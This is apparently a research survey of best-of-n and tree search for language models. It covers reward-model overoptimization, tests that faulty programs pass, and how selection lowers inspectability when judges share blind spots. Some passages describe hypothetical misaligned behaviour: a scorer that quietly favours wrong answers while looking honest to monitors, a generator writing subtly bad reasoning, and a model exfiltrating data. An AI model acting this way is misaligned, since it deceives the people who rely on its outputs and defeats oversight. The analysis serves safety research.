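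The Kullback–Leibler divergence summarises this shift. It is the average logarithm of that factor over the outputs that best-of-n returns:

$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

When outputs can tie, the formula gives an upper bound on the divergence. For n = 16, the formula gives 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Since $e^{1.8}$ is about 6, an output returned by best-of-16 is typically about six times as likely under best-of-16 as under single sampling. For n = 100, the divergence is 3.6 nats and the factor is about 37.

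The divergence measures how far selection has moved the outputs, whether or not they improved. Ranking the samples by an arbitrary rule would give the same 1.8 nats. For rare errors, it is more informative to look at n, the largest factor by which selection can multiply their share of the outputs. Errors that make up 2% of the generator's samples can make up at most 32% of what best-of-16 returns. In the first version of the three-type example, they make up 28%.

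### Theorems on the rise and fall

Khalaf and colleagues use the density $n u^{n-1}$ to study how true quality changes with n. Assuming that every output has its own score and that true quality is bounded, they conclude that average quality follows one of four patterns as n grows: steady improvement, steady decline, a rise and then a fall, or a fall and then a rise. They call the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but it doesn't imply that every selector eventually does harm.

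They also give a condition for each pattern, assuming that quality varies smoothly with the score. The rise and fall occurs when quality increases with the score at the bottom of the range and decreases with it at the top. The condition at the top matters more, because the highest-scoring of many candidates nearly always comes from there. The condition at the bottom is less useful in practice because it treats n as a continuous quantity that can go below 1. The peak may therefore come before n = 1, in which case every extra candidate lowers quality.

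The claim of a single turning point is too broad. In the third version of the example, where a few correct answers outscore the convincing errors, accuracy rises to 81%, falls to 36% and then rises towards 100%, so it has two turning points even when true quality can only be 0 or 1. The proof applies a theorem about a fixed function to one that changes with n. The conclusion holds if quality, plotted against the score, has no more than one turning point. Without that condition, accuracy may fall and then rise again as more candidates are added, so a method that tunes n by looking for a single peak could settle on the wrong one.

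Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask what follows from the selector's average error alone. They let $\varepsilon^2$ be the mean squared difference between score and true quality over the generator's own samples, with both on a scale from 0 to $R_{\max}$. They compare best-of-n with a better policy, and let $C$ measure how heavily one would have to reweight the generator to get that policy. If the better policy gives only correct answers, $C$ is 1/0.30, or about 3.3, in the three-type example. Once n is large enough relative to $C$, best-of-n falls short of the better policy by no more than a constant times

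$$R_{\max}\,\frac{C \log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{n} + \sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

The first term shrinks as n grows because a larger set is more likely to contain a good candidate. The second term grows because best-of-n can make any output up to n times as likely, which can multiply the selector's mean squared error, $\varepsilon^2$, by up to n. If the selector scores convincing errors at just over 1 when they are worth 0, and is otherwise right, $\varepsilon^2$ is about 0.02. The second term is then 0.4 at n = 8 and 1 at n = 50, where, ignoring constants, the bound guarantees nothing. Actual accuracy at n = 50 is 36%.

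There is also a proven lower bound on the loss, which shows that the loss can occur. For any $\varepsilon$ up to 1/4 and any n above some constant, there is a problem on which the selector's error is at most $\varepsilon$ and best-of-n still falls short by about $\sqrt{n\varepsilon^2}$, up to logarithmic factors. The proof puts the selector's mistakes on outputs so rare that they turn up only when n is large. Best-of-n is provably overoptimized at large n in the sense that a low average error can't rule overoptimization out, but it need not happen with a given selector. In the version of the example with ties, $\varepsilon^2$ is also 0.02, yet accuracy never falls.

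The results show that best-of-n with the right n does nearly as well as any method could, given the selector's error, when the better policy doesn't require making any single output much more likely. The three-type example meets that condition, since no correct answer needs to become more than 3.3 times as likely. But the right n differs between problems and the user doesn't know it, so Huang, Block and colleagues propose a selection rule with a separate setting for caution.

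### Whether the premises hold

Wrong answers do sometimes outscore correct ones. Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues (*Majority of the Bests*, 2025) drew 1,400 solutions to one mathematics question from Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, and scored them with a reward model called ArmoRM. The scores of correct and incorrect solutions overlapped. A single sample was right 30% of the time, and best-of-n did better but stayed below 80% even at large n. This result is closer to the version with ties than to the version that collapses. Overlapping scores are enough to limit the gain from selection, but accuracy falls only if wrong answers become more common towards the top of the score range.

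The more common convincing errors are, the fewer samples it takes for them to lower accuracy. An error that makes up a share $p$ of the samples has an even chance of appearing at least once in about $0.69/p$ samples. That is 35 samples for a 2% error and about 6,900 for one that occurs once in 10,000 samples. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) reports that best-of-n accuracy on GSM8K fell from a peak of 79.3% to 71.5% at n = 512, when a 3-billion-parameter Llama model generated the answers and a reward model called OASST selected among them. If 2% of the samples on every problem were errors that outscored all the correct answers, accuracy at n = 512 would be close to zero. The reported loss of about a tenth would fit either a rate of roughly one such error in 5,000 samples on every problem, or frequent such errors on a tenth of the problems and none on the rest.

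The second is probably closer to the truth, because problems differ a great deal. When Rakhsha and colleagues ran best-of-64 on 500 mathematics problems, about 175 had a success rate between 10% and 90%, and the system nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed on the rest. Average accuracy can therefore look almost flat while selection helps on some problems and makes results much worse on others. On BigBench-Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks, Yu and colleagues saw accuracy drop from 17.3% to 1.7%, so high-scoring errors must have affected most of the problems the system could otherwise solve.

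A better selector delays the fall in accuracy but may not prevent it. Suppose an improved selector recognises nine in ten of the convincing errors in the first version of the example and scores them like ordinary errors. The convincing errors it still misses make up 0.2% of samples. Accuracy then peaks at about 97% with 15 candidates and is still 82% at n = 100, but drops to about 13% at n = 1,000, the level the old selector reached at n = 100. The new selector is a large improvement for a system that draws a few dozen candidates. To prevent the fall at every n, it would have to stop ranking any error, however rare, above the best correct answers.

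Yu and colleagues doubt that better training can achieve this, because developers can collect examples of good answers but can't list every way of exploiting a scorer. On GSM8K, accuracy rose and then fell as the number of candidates grew with all three reward models they tested, including two from the newer Skywork series. All three models were small, so it's hard to infer from them how many candidates a much larger selector could handle. When a program can check the whole answer exactly, as Lean can with a formal proof, a wrong proof can't outscore a correct one, so drawing more candidates doesn't cause this kind of fall.

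## What experiments with best-of-n and tree search found

### Searching against a trained scorer

In experiments by Cobbe and colleagues, a 6-billion-parameter system drew 100 candidate solutions per problem and returned the one its verifier ranked first. It slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that answered once, a gain they equate to roughly a thirtyfold increase in model size. Accuracy fell beyond 400 candidates. They suggest that, as the search grows, the risk of finding "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier" eventually outweighs the benefit of having more correct solutions to choose from.

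Two of their other results fit that explanation. Accuracy improved when they took a vote among several of the top-ranked solutions. Voting worked best with the top three to five of 100 candidates, and with about the top 30 of 3,200. One would expect this if the highest score is often a fluke. They also found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, and they infer that the verifier may rely on fairly coarse rules to tell a given generator's solutions apart. Such rules can work well on typical candidates and still fail on the unusual ones that a large search finds.

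For tasks without an answer key, people have to judge each output, and plotting a precise curve would take a great many judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They used this "gold" model to compare 100,000 pairs of outputs, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. Finally, they ran best-of-n with a smaller model as the selector and recorded the gold model's score for each selected output.

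The gold score rose at first and later fell, although the selector's own score kept going up. This is overoptimization, the range in which more selection raises the score while true quality declines. If $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the generator, the gold score follows

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where the gold score of an average sample counts as zero, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the selector. The first term is the gain from selecting, and the second is the loss from selecting on the selector's mistakes. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000. They then ran an experiment up to n = 60,000, and the formula predicted the result well.

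The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. Because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, the gold score falls slowly as more candidates are added. If it peaked at n = 100, it would take about five million candidates to bring it back to the level of a single sample. In this setting, a moderate overshoot lowers the gold score only slightly. The fall in the previous section's three-type example is far steeper because one type of error beat every correct answer.

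Larger reward models and more training data both gave better gold scores. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A generator with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

The gold model is only a model of human preferences, and most of the prompts were general instructions without a single right answer. The experiment therefore measures how far a copy of the gold model departs from it under selection, not how often the selected answers contained mistakes or whether a person would have noticed them. It does show that ordinary, accidental errors in a selector are enough to produce the rise and fall.

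### A scorer that slightly prefers wrong answers

A selector's mistakes can be deliberate. Suppose a scorer gives nearly the same scores as an honest one but can tell which answers are right and favours wrong ones whenever the scores are close. With 100 candidates, the highest scores are close together. Suppose each of the top three candidates has an 80% chance of being right, independently of the others. An honest scorer returns a right answer 80% of the time, but the adverse scorer returns a wrong one whenever any of the three is wrong, so its accuracy is $0.8^3$, or 51%.

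Someone who monitored only the honest scores would hardly notice the damage. If these scores are normally distributed, the chosen candidate's honest score drops from about 2.5 to 2.4 standard deviations above the average. The damage also grows with selection, because a larger pool contains more near-ties at the top. Among the top five candidates, the same trick would reduce accuracy to 33%.

This case is artificial, because a developer who has the honest score can select with it directly and has little reason to use a scorer they don't trust. A misaligned generator seems a more realistic worry than a misaligned scorer, but its task would be harder, since it would have to write subtly bad reasoning instead of only selecting it. Best-of-n results are also weak evidence about what would happen if the adverse score were used as a reward in training. The example mainly shows that a selector can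 agree closely with a trusted scorer on average and still make much worse choices.

### Programs that pass incomplete tests

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied systems that keep generating programs until one passes its tests. They used two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, each of which has a standard set of tests and a much more thorough set that other researchers added later. They used the standard tests to select a program and the thorough tests to check whether it was correct.

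Resampling of this kind can raise accuracy only up to a limit. The chance that the first program to pass is correct equals the share of correct programs among those that pass, and more attempts at a given task can't change that share. This matches the version of the three-type example in which convincing errors tie with correct answers. Weaker models had lower limits because a larger share of their passing programs were wrong. In many cases, a weaker model with unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o.

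The team then asked how many attempts are worth making if a faulty program does harm. They gave a value of 1 to a correct program, 0 to no program, and a penalty of between 0 and 8 to a faulty program that passed. If the penalty is high enough, the best number of attempts is zero. At a penalty of 4, it was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even though the calculation treated computing time as free.

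Later attempts are riskier, even though each is independent of the last, because tasks differ in difficulty. The model solves easy tasks in an attempt or two, and the tasks that remain are the ones on which it writes faulty programs. Suppose that on a hard task each attempt has a 1% chance of being correct and a 3% chance of being wrong but passing. A system that keeps trying until a program passes will return a faulty one 75% of the time. If a correct program scores 1 and a faulty one scores −4, the average score on such a task is −2.75. For some families of models, including Code Llama, the rate of false passes rose much more slowly with the number of attempts, and Stroebl and colleagues found no obvious reason for the difference.

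This setup accepts the first program that passes, so a later one can't displace it. More attempts therefore never hurt if a faulty program is no worse than no program. In Cobbe and colleagues' experiment, a convincing error could replace a correct solution the system had already found, which is why accuracy itself fell.

The team read ten faulty programs by hand and found ordinary bugs in cases that the standard tests did not cover. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also converted decimals to whole numbers. The standard tests missed this because they contained only whole numbers. Another program failed on an empty list, and a third gave the right output but was too slow on large inputs.

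The faulty programs were also worse in ways the tests did not measure. The researchers had asked for particular naming styles, comments, and limits on the length of lines and functions. Programs that passed only the standard tests followed these instructions less often than correct ones, on every measure and across models of different strengths. Untidy code is harder to review, but the untidiness is also a sign that the code may be faulty. Because the tests ignore style, selecting programs by their test results does not particularly favour faulty programs that look tidy. A judge model that rewarded tidiness could make untidiness a less reliable sign of faults.

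The models in this study are old, and people wrote the tests, whereas a coding agent often has to write its own. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that stronger models' wrong outputs pass fixed checks more often. This is compatible with the earlier result, because the two papers describe different proportions. Suppose a weak model is right 20% of the time and 10% of its wrong programs pass, while a strong model is right 90% of the time and 30% of its wrong programs pass. A passing program from the weak model is wrong 29% of the time, against 3% for the strong model. The strong model is much safer to rely on, but the tests are less likely to catch its mistakes.

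### What tree search adds

Because tree search also scores unfinished solutions, it can commit to an error before the error becomes visible. In the Jeff and Brad problem, "Brad gets 100" might look like a reasonable opening. In best-of-n, it would lead to one complete solution among several, and the scorer would evaluate that solution with its impossible result, in which Jeff receives 400 dollars out of a total of 100. A tree search that keeps only the best opening would extend only this one if it scored highest, so every finished candidate would contain the same mistake and the final ranking could not select a sound solution.

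Most of the experiments use beam search, a form of tree search that keeps a fixed number of partial solutions at each step and never returns to the others. If the scorer has a 95% chance of keeping at least one sound partial solution at each step, the chance that one survives eight steps is 66%. The winner's curse also applies at every step. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) traces this bias to 1993 work on reinforcement learning and treats best-of-n as beam search with a single step.

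Tree search wastes less effort than best-of-n on solutions that start badly. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared beam search, a form of tree search, with best-of-n on 500 competition problems, using a version of Google's PaLM 2 and a process reward model. With small budgets, beam search was clearly better. Its advantage shrank as the budget grew towards 256 solutions, and it often fell behind. A third method looked up to three steps ahead before scoring each step. This should have made the scores more accurate, but the method generally did worst for the same total computation.

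Snell and colleagues attribute the loss to search exploiting the scorer, and their examples support this. Some solutions it found ended in repetitive steps with little content, while others consisted of only one or two steps. Both are plausible results of using a scorer that estimates the chance of success from the steps so far. Harmless repetition need not lower the estimate, and a very short solution has few steps where the scorer could detect a mistake. A person would probably notice the repetition at once, but a missing step in a short and otherwise tidy solution is easier to overlook.

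In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) examined where search lost correct solutions. They tested two models with 7 billion parameters on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution was correct. With one solution per problem, search was far ahead of independent sampling, by over 20 percentage points on GSM8K with a process reward model. With 16 solutions, independent sampling had caught up, and with 32 it led by about 5 points on GSM8K and nearly 30 on MATH. Search fell behind even though it generated and scored eight possible steps for every one it kept.

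To find the cause, Yu, Li and Wang had the model complete partial solutions several times and called a partial solution valid if any completion reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the problems that search with an outcome-trained scorer had failed to solve, depending on the model and the problems, the search had at some step generated valid partial solutions and discarded them all. In the rest, the generator had at some step produced no valid partial solution. Generating more options at a step helped little, because the scorer often failed to keep the valid ones.

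High coverage does not guarantee that the user receives a correct answer. Thirty-two independent solutions may well include a correct one, but it still has to be selected, and the scorer that discarded valid steps might also fail at that. The result is most relevant when the final solution can be checked exactly, as with formal proofs, because an imperfect scorer used during the search then discards solutions that the final check would have accepted.

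In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) ran a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and its matching process reward model on 23 sets of mathematics problems. They measured the accuracy of the single answer returned for each problem.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority vote of 8 | 71.4% |
| Best-of-8, by the last step's score | 72.7% |
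| Best-of-8, by the sum of the step scores | 67.6% |
| Beam search (better of two versions) | 71.9% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0% |
| At least one of 8 correct | 79.8% |

Beam search and Monte Carlo tree search did not perform significantly differently from best-of-8, but they generated many more tokens. Monte Carlo tree search runs partial solutions to the end and can return to neglected branches. Here it used only the scores of finished solutions. Greedy best-first search, which always extends the highest-scoring partial solution, did poorly, perhaps partly because it finished fewer solutions than the other methods. Tree search returned solutions with fewer steps than best-of-n did, as in Snell and colleagues' examples. Adding up the step scores, which can reward a solution just for having more steps, did worse than a plain vote.

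Cinquin and colleagues blame the unreliable scoring of partial solutions. The correlation between score and final correctness was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Some of that gap would exist even with a perfect scorer, because early in a solution the final answer still depends on everything the model has yet to write. Discarding a partial solution early, when scores are less predictive, also removes the whole family of solutions that could have followed from it.

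Results from other settings are more favourable to tree search. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) reports that a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model guided by step scores was about as accurate as the 32-billion-parameter version on three mathematics datasets. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026), a theoretical paper, finds that beam search has a fundamental advantage over methods that choose among complete solutions. So although other evidence shows that tree search often fails to beat best-of-n, it can still be far better than a single answer from the same model.

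### Larger pools that made checking easier

In experiments with Gemini 1.5 Pro, Zhao and colleagues found that the judge picked a correct answer more often as the number of candidates increased, although one would expect more candidates to make this harder. They looked only at questions for which at least one candidate was correct, and left out those that voting already solved and those that the model nearly always got right or nearly always got wrong.

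They attribute this to the quality of the correct solutions. Some correct solutions skip a step or contain a minor slip, and a careful judge may reject them. A larger pool is more likely to contain a correct solution that is complete and clearly argued. This resembles the third version of the three-type example, in which a few correct answers are so clear that they outscore the convincing errors. A larger pool also contains more well-written wrong solutions, so the effect depends on rigour being harder to achieve with a wrong answer than with a right one, as it apparently was on these benchmarks.

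The overall results with 200 candidates per question were good:

| Benchmark | Single answer | Majority vote | Judge's choice | Correct candidate available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (15 questions) | 7% | 27% | 53% | 73% |
| MATH (500) | 85% | 92% | 93% | 99% |
| LiveBench mathematics (200) | 52% | 59% | 68% | 82% |
| LiveBench reasoning (140) | 45% | 54% | 69% | 98% |

These figures come from single runs, and on the AIME the gap between voting and the judge is only four questions. The full procedure cost about $650 per AIME question at the prices of the time. As the last column shows, the system had a correct candidate for nearly every LiveBench reasoning question, but it returned a wrong answer to about three in ten.

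The gain over voting depended on how carefully the judge checked the solutions. On MATH, scoring each solution separately gave 457 correct answers, slightly fewer than the 460 from voting. Comparing the leading candidates in pairs raised the total to 467, because the judge could look for errors where two solutions disagreed. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, a much cheaper model, as the judge, selection still clearly beat voting on the AIME and on the reasoning questions. It was only one question ahead on LiveBench mathematics and fell behind on MATH, with 456.

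Zhao and colleagues used the solutions left over from these experiments to build a test for other models, with one right and one wrong solution for each question. Given simple instructions, GPT-4o recognised 31% of the wrong solutions as wrong, and OpenAI's o1-preview recognised 69%. Newer models would presumably do better, but the result suggests that errors which cause trouble for one model's search can also convince other companies' models, so replacing the judge doesn't necessarily remove these errors.

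A more recent scorer works backwards from the answer. In *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, Korman (2026) trained a second model to reconstruct a generator's reasoning from the question and the answer. It scores a candidate by how likely the candidate's reasoning is given its answer. The model was also trained on incorrect solutions so that it would assign them lower probabilities. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining four numbers to reach a target, choosing by this score gave a selection accuracy of 96.9%, compared with 75.3% for majority voting.

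That is a large improvement for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, but 96.9% is probably the accuracy on puzzles for which a correct candidate was available, since the generator found a correct answer to only 91% of the puzzles within 32 attempts. Countdown also suits the method well because, as Korman notes, its answer is a whole arithmetic expression, which shows much more of the solution than the single number that answers a word problem. Countdown doesn't strictly need a scorer, though, because a few lines of code can check any answer exactly.

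### When selection helps and when it harms

The effect of search depends on how often the generator is right without it. Snell and colleagues divided their problems into five levels according to the model's success rate. On the two easiest levels, beam search became less accurate as its budget grew, although best-of-n did not. On the next two, beam search consistently beat best-of-n, and on the hardest level no method made much progress. When most single answers are already correct, search can add little, and the bad solutions that the scorer occasionally ranks highest can lower accuracy more than its correct rankings raise it. Even a mediocre scorer can help a great deal when correct answers are uncommon but the generator sometimes produces them.

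Snell and colleagues used this pattern to choose the best search settings for each difficulty level. They found that this could nearly match best-of-n with a quarter of the computation, for example 16 solutions instead of 64. However, they estimated difficulty from 2,048 samples per question and did not count the computation this took. They also compared a small model plus extra sampling with a model about 14 times as large, using the same total computation. Extra sampling could work better on problems where the small model already had some success, but the larger model did better on the hardest problems.

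A scorer also has to suit the generator and the problems. Snell and colleagues first trained one on the human step labels that Lightman and colleagues had published, and found that even best-of-n exploited it easily. They suspect the labels were a poor match because GPT-4 had written the labelled solutions, while their own generator was PaLM 2. Cinquin and colleagues' process reward model tracked correctness better on GSM8K and MATH, for which it had training data, than on the other problem sets. In Yu, Li and Wang's experiments, search with 32 solutions had a 19-point deficit on one difficulty level of MATH, which grew to 26 points when the scorer's training data left out that level. The generator's training data left it out too, so the scorer may not account for all of the change.

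More scoring helps only with some kinds of error. If a judge's verdict on a solution varies at random, averaging 50 verdicts, as Zhao and colleagues did, gives a much more reliable score. But when judges share a blind spot, adding more of them can make an error more likely. If each judge has a 60% chance of accepting a particular wrong answer, a majority of three will accept it 65% of the time, and a majority of eleven 75% of the time. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reports this kind of effect when judge models with shared blind spots are added to a system.

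Most of these experiments count a wrong answer and no answer as equally bad, which favours always returning the best candidate available, even when the system can't answer the question well. Stroebl and colleagues' calculation shows how quickly the best approach changes when a wrong answer does damage. Generating 400 candidates and choosing one with a fairly good verifier may be an excellent choice for a homework problem, but could be worse than leaving the task to a person when writing code for a security-sensitive system.

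### Selecting for persuasiveness itself

In all these experiments, outputs can be judged by some standard other than the score, even if it is only another model's opinion, but persuasive writing has no such standard built in. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) use tree search to write arguments on contested questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics. At each step, a controller chooses a rhetorical move and a theme, a generator writes the next part of the argument, and a judge model scores the results. The search keeps the highest-scoring partial arguments and returns the finished argument with the highest score.

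This comes close to selecting for persuasiveness directly. Bamberger and colleagues report that the sequence of moves in an argument predicts how well a judge model will rate it, and that the judge's ratings correlate with those of human readers. They were also able to use this pattern to steer the generator towards promising combinations of moves it had not yet tried.

The criteria they name for judging finished texts include following the instructions, coherence and suitable style. An argument can meet all three while resting on a false claim. In one of their examples, the controller selects the success of existing bans as the theme and an example as the rhetorical move. The system then starts the next sentence with "For example", and the model has to supply a success, here California's ban on single-use plastics. If one candidate cites a real but modest result and another invents an impressive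 one, these criteria do not favour the first.

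## What inspectability is, and whether selection lowers it

A wrong answer does less harm if the person who receives it notices the mistake. Inspectability is how reliably an inspector with limited time can tell from an output and its reasoning whether the output is right. It depends on the inspector as well as the output. A specialist with an afternoon may easily judge a proof that a student with five minutes can't.

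An inspector can go wrong by accepting a wrong output or by rejecting a correct one. Let $w$ be the share of outputs that are wrong, $m$ the inspector's miss rate (the chance of accepting a wrong output) and $h$ the chance of accepting a correct one. Among the outputs that the inspector accepts, the share of wrong ones is

$$\frac{w\,m}{w\,m + (1-w)\,h}.$$

This is the undetected share, which is how often a user who acts on every accepted output will act on a mistake. Selection can raise or lower this share, because selection may lower $w$ by removing errors and raise $m$ by leaving the ones that are hard to spot.

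### Legibility, faithfulness and monitorability

Legibility is how easily a reader can follow and check a piece of reasoning. Reasoning can be legible without being inspectable, faithful or monitorable. Suppose a model always picks the first supplier on a list, then writes a clear, accurate comparison of prices to support the choice. The comparison leaves out that the supplier can't deliver in time, so a reader can't tell from it that the choice is bad. The reader also can't tell that the order of the list decided the choice, or that the model would choose another supplier if the order changed.

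Faithfulness is how far the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer. Suppose a model reasons in a private shorthand, and changing any line changes its answer. If no person or program can decode the shorthand, the reasoning is faithful but has none of the other properties. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, instead describe faithfulness as typically meaning that the reasoning reliably supports the output, which it can do without having produced it.

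Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict properties of a model's behaviour from its written reasoning. Suppose a model's reasoning turns into stray symbols whenever the model is about to send data to an outside server. A monitor that has processed enough past runs can learn the pattern and raise an alarm in time, even though nobody can read the symbols, they play no part in the model's decision, and they don't show whether its answer is right.

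An answer can also be inspectable when the reasoning given for it is useless, because an inspector may not need the reasoning. If a model writes a page of irrelevant jumble and then reports that 8,051 is 83 times 97, anyone can multiply the two numbers to check. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) mention in *Variation in Verification* that checking a factorisation is trivial compared with finding it.

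### Four premises and an example

The argument that selection makes outputs harder to inspect goes as follows:

1. The selector removes the errors it can detect.
2. The inspector shares some of the selector's blind spots.
3. The errors that survive are therefore disproportionately ones that the inspector misses.
4. The inspector usually doesn't see the rejected candidates, whose disagreement would have been a warning.

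The claim that the selector removes detectable errors is nearly true by definition. The exception is when every candidate contains an obvious mistake. Best-of-n removes an error only if another candidate scores higher, so it must return one of these candidates, and an inspector will probably catch the mistake.

Suppose an inspector in the three-type example accepts every correct answer, catches every ordinary error (68% of samples) and misses every convincing error (2%). The table shows the results when convincing errors outscore correct answers and when they tie with them.

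| Convincing errors | Measure | n = 1 | n = 8 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outscore correct answers | Accuracy | 30% | 81% | 13% |
| | Miss rate | 3% | 77% | 100% |
| | Undetected share | 6% | 16% | 87% |
| Tie with correct answers | Accuracy | 30% | 89% | 94% |
| | Miss rate | 3% | 57% | 100% |
| | Undetected share | 6% | 6% | 6% |

When convincing errors outscore correct answers, accuracy and the undetected share both rise between n = 1 and n = 8. Testing the system against an answer key would show a large improvement, even though someone who relied on inspection would be misled more than twice as often per accepted answer.

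In the version with ties, the miss rate also climbs towards 100%, because selection removes nearly all the errors that were easy to find. But there are also far fewer errors, and an accepted answer is as likely to be right as before. A higher miss rate after selection would therefore not be enough on its own for an experiment to show that selection had made anyone worse off.

Selection also reduces the inspector's work. An inspector who reads single samples until one passes will read about three on average, and 6% of the accepted answers will be wrong. With best-of-8, the first answer passes 95% of the time, but 16% of the accepted answers are wrong. For a busy reader of low-stakes answers, the saved reading may justify the extra errors.

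### How much the blind spots must overlap

The inspector in the example is unrealistic, since hardly anyone catches every ordinary error. Suppose instead that the inspector misses a share $m_o$ of ordinary errors and a share $m_c$ of convincing ones. When convincing errors outscore correct answers, best-of-8 raises the undetected share only if

$$\frac{0.046\,m_o + 0.149\,m_c}{0.805} > \frac{0.68\,m_o + 0.02\,m_c}{0.30}.$$

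Each side is the ratio of undetected errors to correct answers, with best-of-8 on the left and a single sample on the right. The condition holds only if $m_c$ is more than about 19 times $m_o$. Since $m_c$ can't exceed 1, best-of-8 lowers this ratio for any inspector who misses more than about 5% of ordinary errors.

If the inspector misses 10% of both kinds of error, regardless of the selector's blind spots, the undetected share falls from 19% at n = 1 to 2% at n = 8. It then rises to 40% at n = 100 because most outputs are wrong by that point. So the argument holds only if the inspector shares the selector's blind spots to a considerable degree, at least while selection is still removing many ordinary errors.

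A better generator makes fewer errors for selection to remove, so the condition is much easier to meet. If a generator is right 90% of the time, makes ordinary errors 8% of the time and makes convincing errors 2% of the time, best-of-4 raises its accuracy to 92%. It also raises the undetected share for any inspector who is more than about 1.4 times as likely to miss a convincing error as an ordinary one. On many tasks, the strongest current models are closer to this case than to the original example, so even a modest overlap in blind spots could matter for them.

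### Shared mistakes among models

Only a selector's systematic mistakes, not its random ones, are likely to recur when someone else looks at the same output. In the normal-distribution example of the winner's curse, the selector overrates the winner among 100 candidates by about 1.8 on average. If the inspector's error on each output has a correlation of $\rho$ with the selector's, the inspector overrates the winner by about $1.8\rho$, which is zero if their errors are independent and the full 1.8 if they are identical.

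Language models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, against 13% if each had picked among the wrong options at random. On a second set of 71 models, the figures were 60% and 33%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared wrong answers more often. Accuracy had a separate effect, as the wrong answers of more accurate models coincided more often even when the models came from different developers.

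Random picking is a lenient baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. This hardly matters for inspection, since a second model will pass an error that every model tends to make. A larger problem is that the models were choosing answers, not checking reasoning. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's, the marker overrated less accurate models because it counted any wrong answer they shared as correct. A judge that reads a full solution might notice a flaw that it would have missed when answering on its own.

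Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, came closer to testing judges. They measured how similar two models are with

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the models agree and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree. If two models are each right 80% of the time on questions with four options, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is about 0.65. If they actually agree on 75% of the questions, $\kappa$ is about 0.28. The published version uses the probabilities that the models give to each option, so that near-ties count as partial agreement.

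Nine judge models then marked other models' free-text answers as right or wrong without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that were more similar to themselves. After the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the models being marked, the correlation between similarity and marks was between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, a Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, compared with 67% of a Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version, the Llama model was more accurate, scoring 51% to the smaller Qwen model's 41%. Goel and colleagues also report that models' mistakes have become more similar as the models have become more capable.

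Adding judges gives less protection than it would if their errors were independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) converts the average correlation $\bar\phi$ between the errors of $k$ judges into an equivalent number of independent judges, which is $k/(1+(k-1)\bar\phi)$ for equally correlated judges. Its nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39, making them equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open models that compared pairs of responses were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate their shared errors.

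A correlation of 0.39 is enough for the argument in one of the two examples here, but not in the other. Suppose a selector and an inspector each miss 20% of errors, and their misses have this correlation. The inspector then misses 51% of the errors that the selector missed and 12% of those that it caught, a ratio of about four. With these miss rates, selection helps in the original example, where the undetected share falls from 24% at n = 1 to 9% at n = 8. With the generator that is right 90% of the time, best-of-4 raises accuracy by two points but nearly doubles the undetected share, from 2.2% to 4.1%.

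This calculation uses a correlation from judging tasks that involved no selection, and an average correlation may understate the problem. The 51 items that all nine judges got wrong are a small part of the total, but a search through many candidates will tend to select outputs of that kind. An inspector who disagrees with the selector on most outputs could still agree with it on those.

### Whether the remaining errors are harder to catch

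Zhou and colleagues tested how a generator's strength affects how well checkers catch its errors. They used 14 open models and GPT-4o as both generators and checkers, on more than 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Each checker read a solution, wrote an assessment and gave a verdict. As generators became stronger, checkers caught a substantially smaller share of their wrong answers, while the share of correct answers they accepted rose only slightly.

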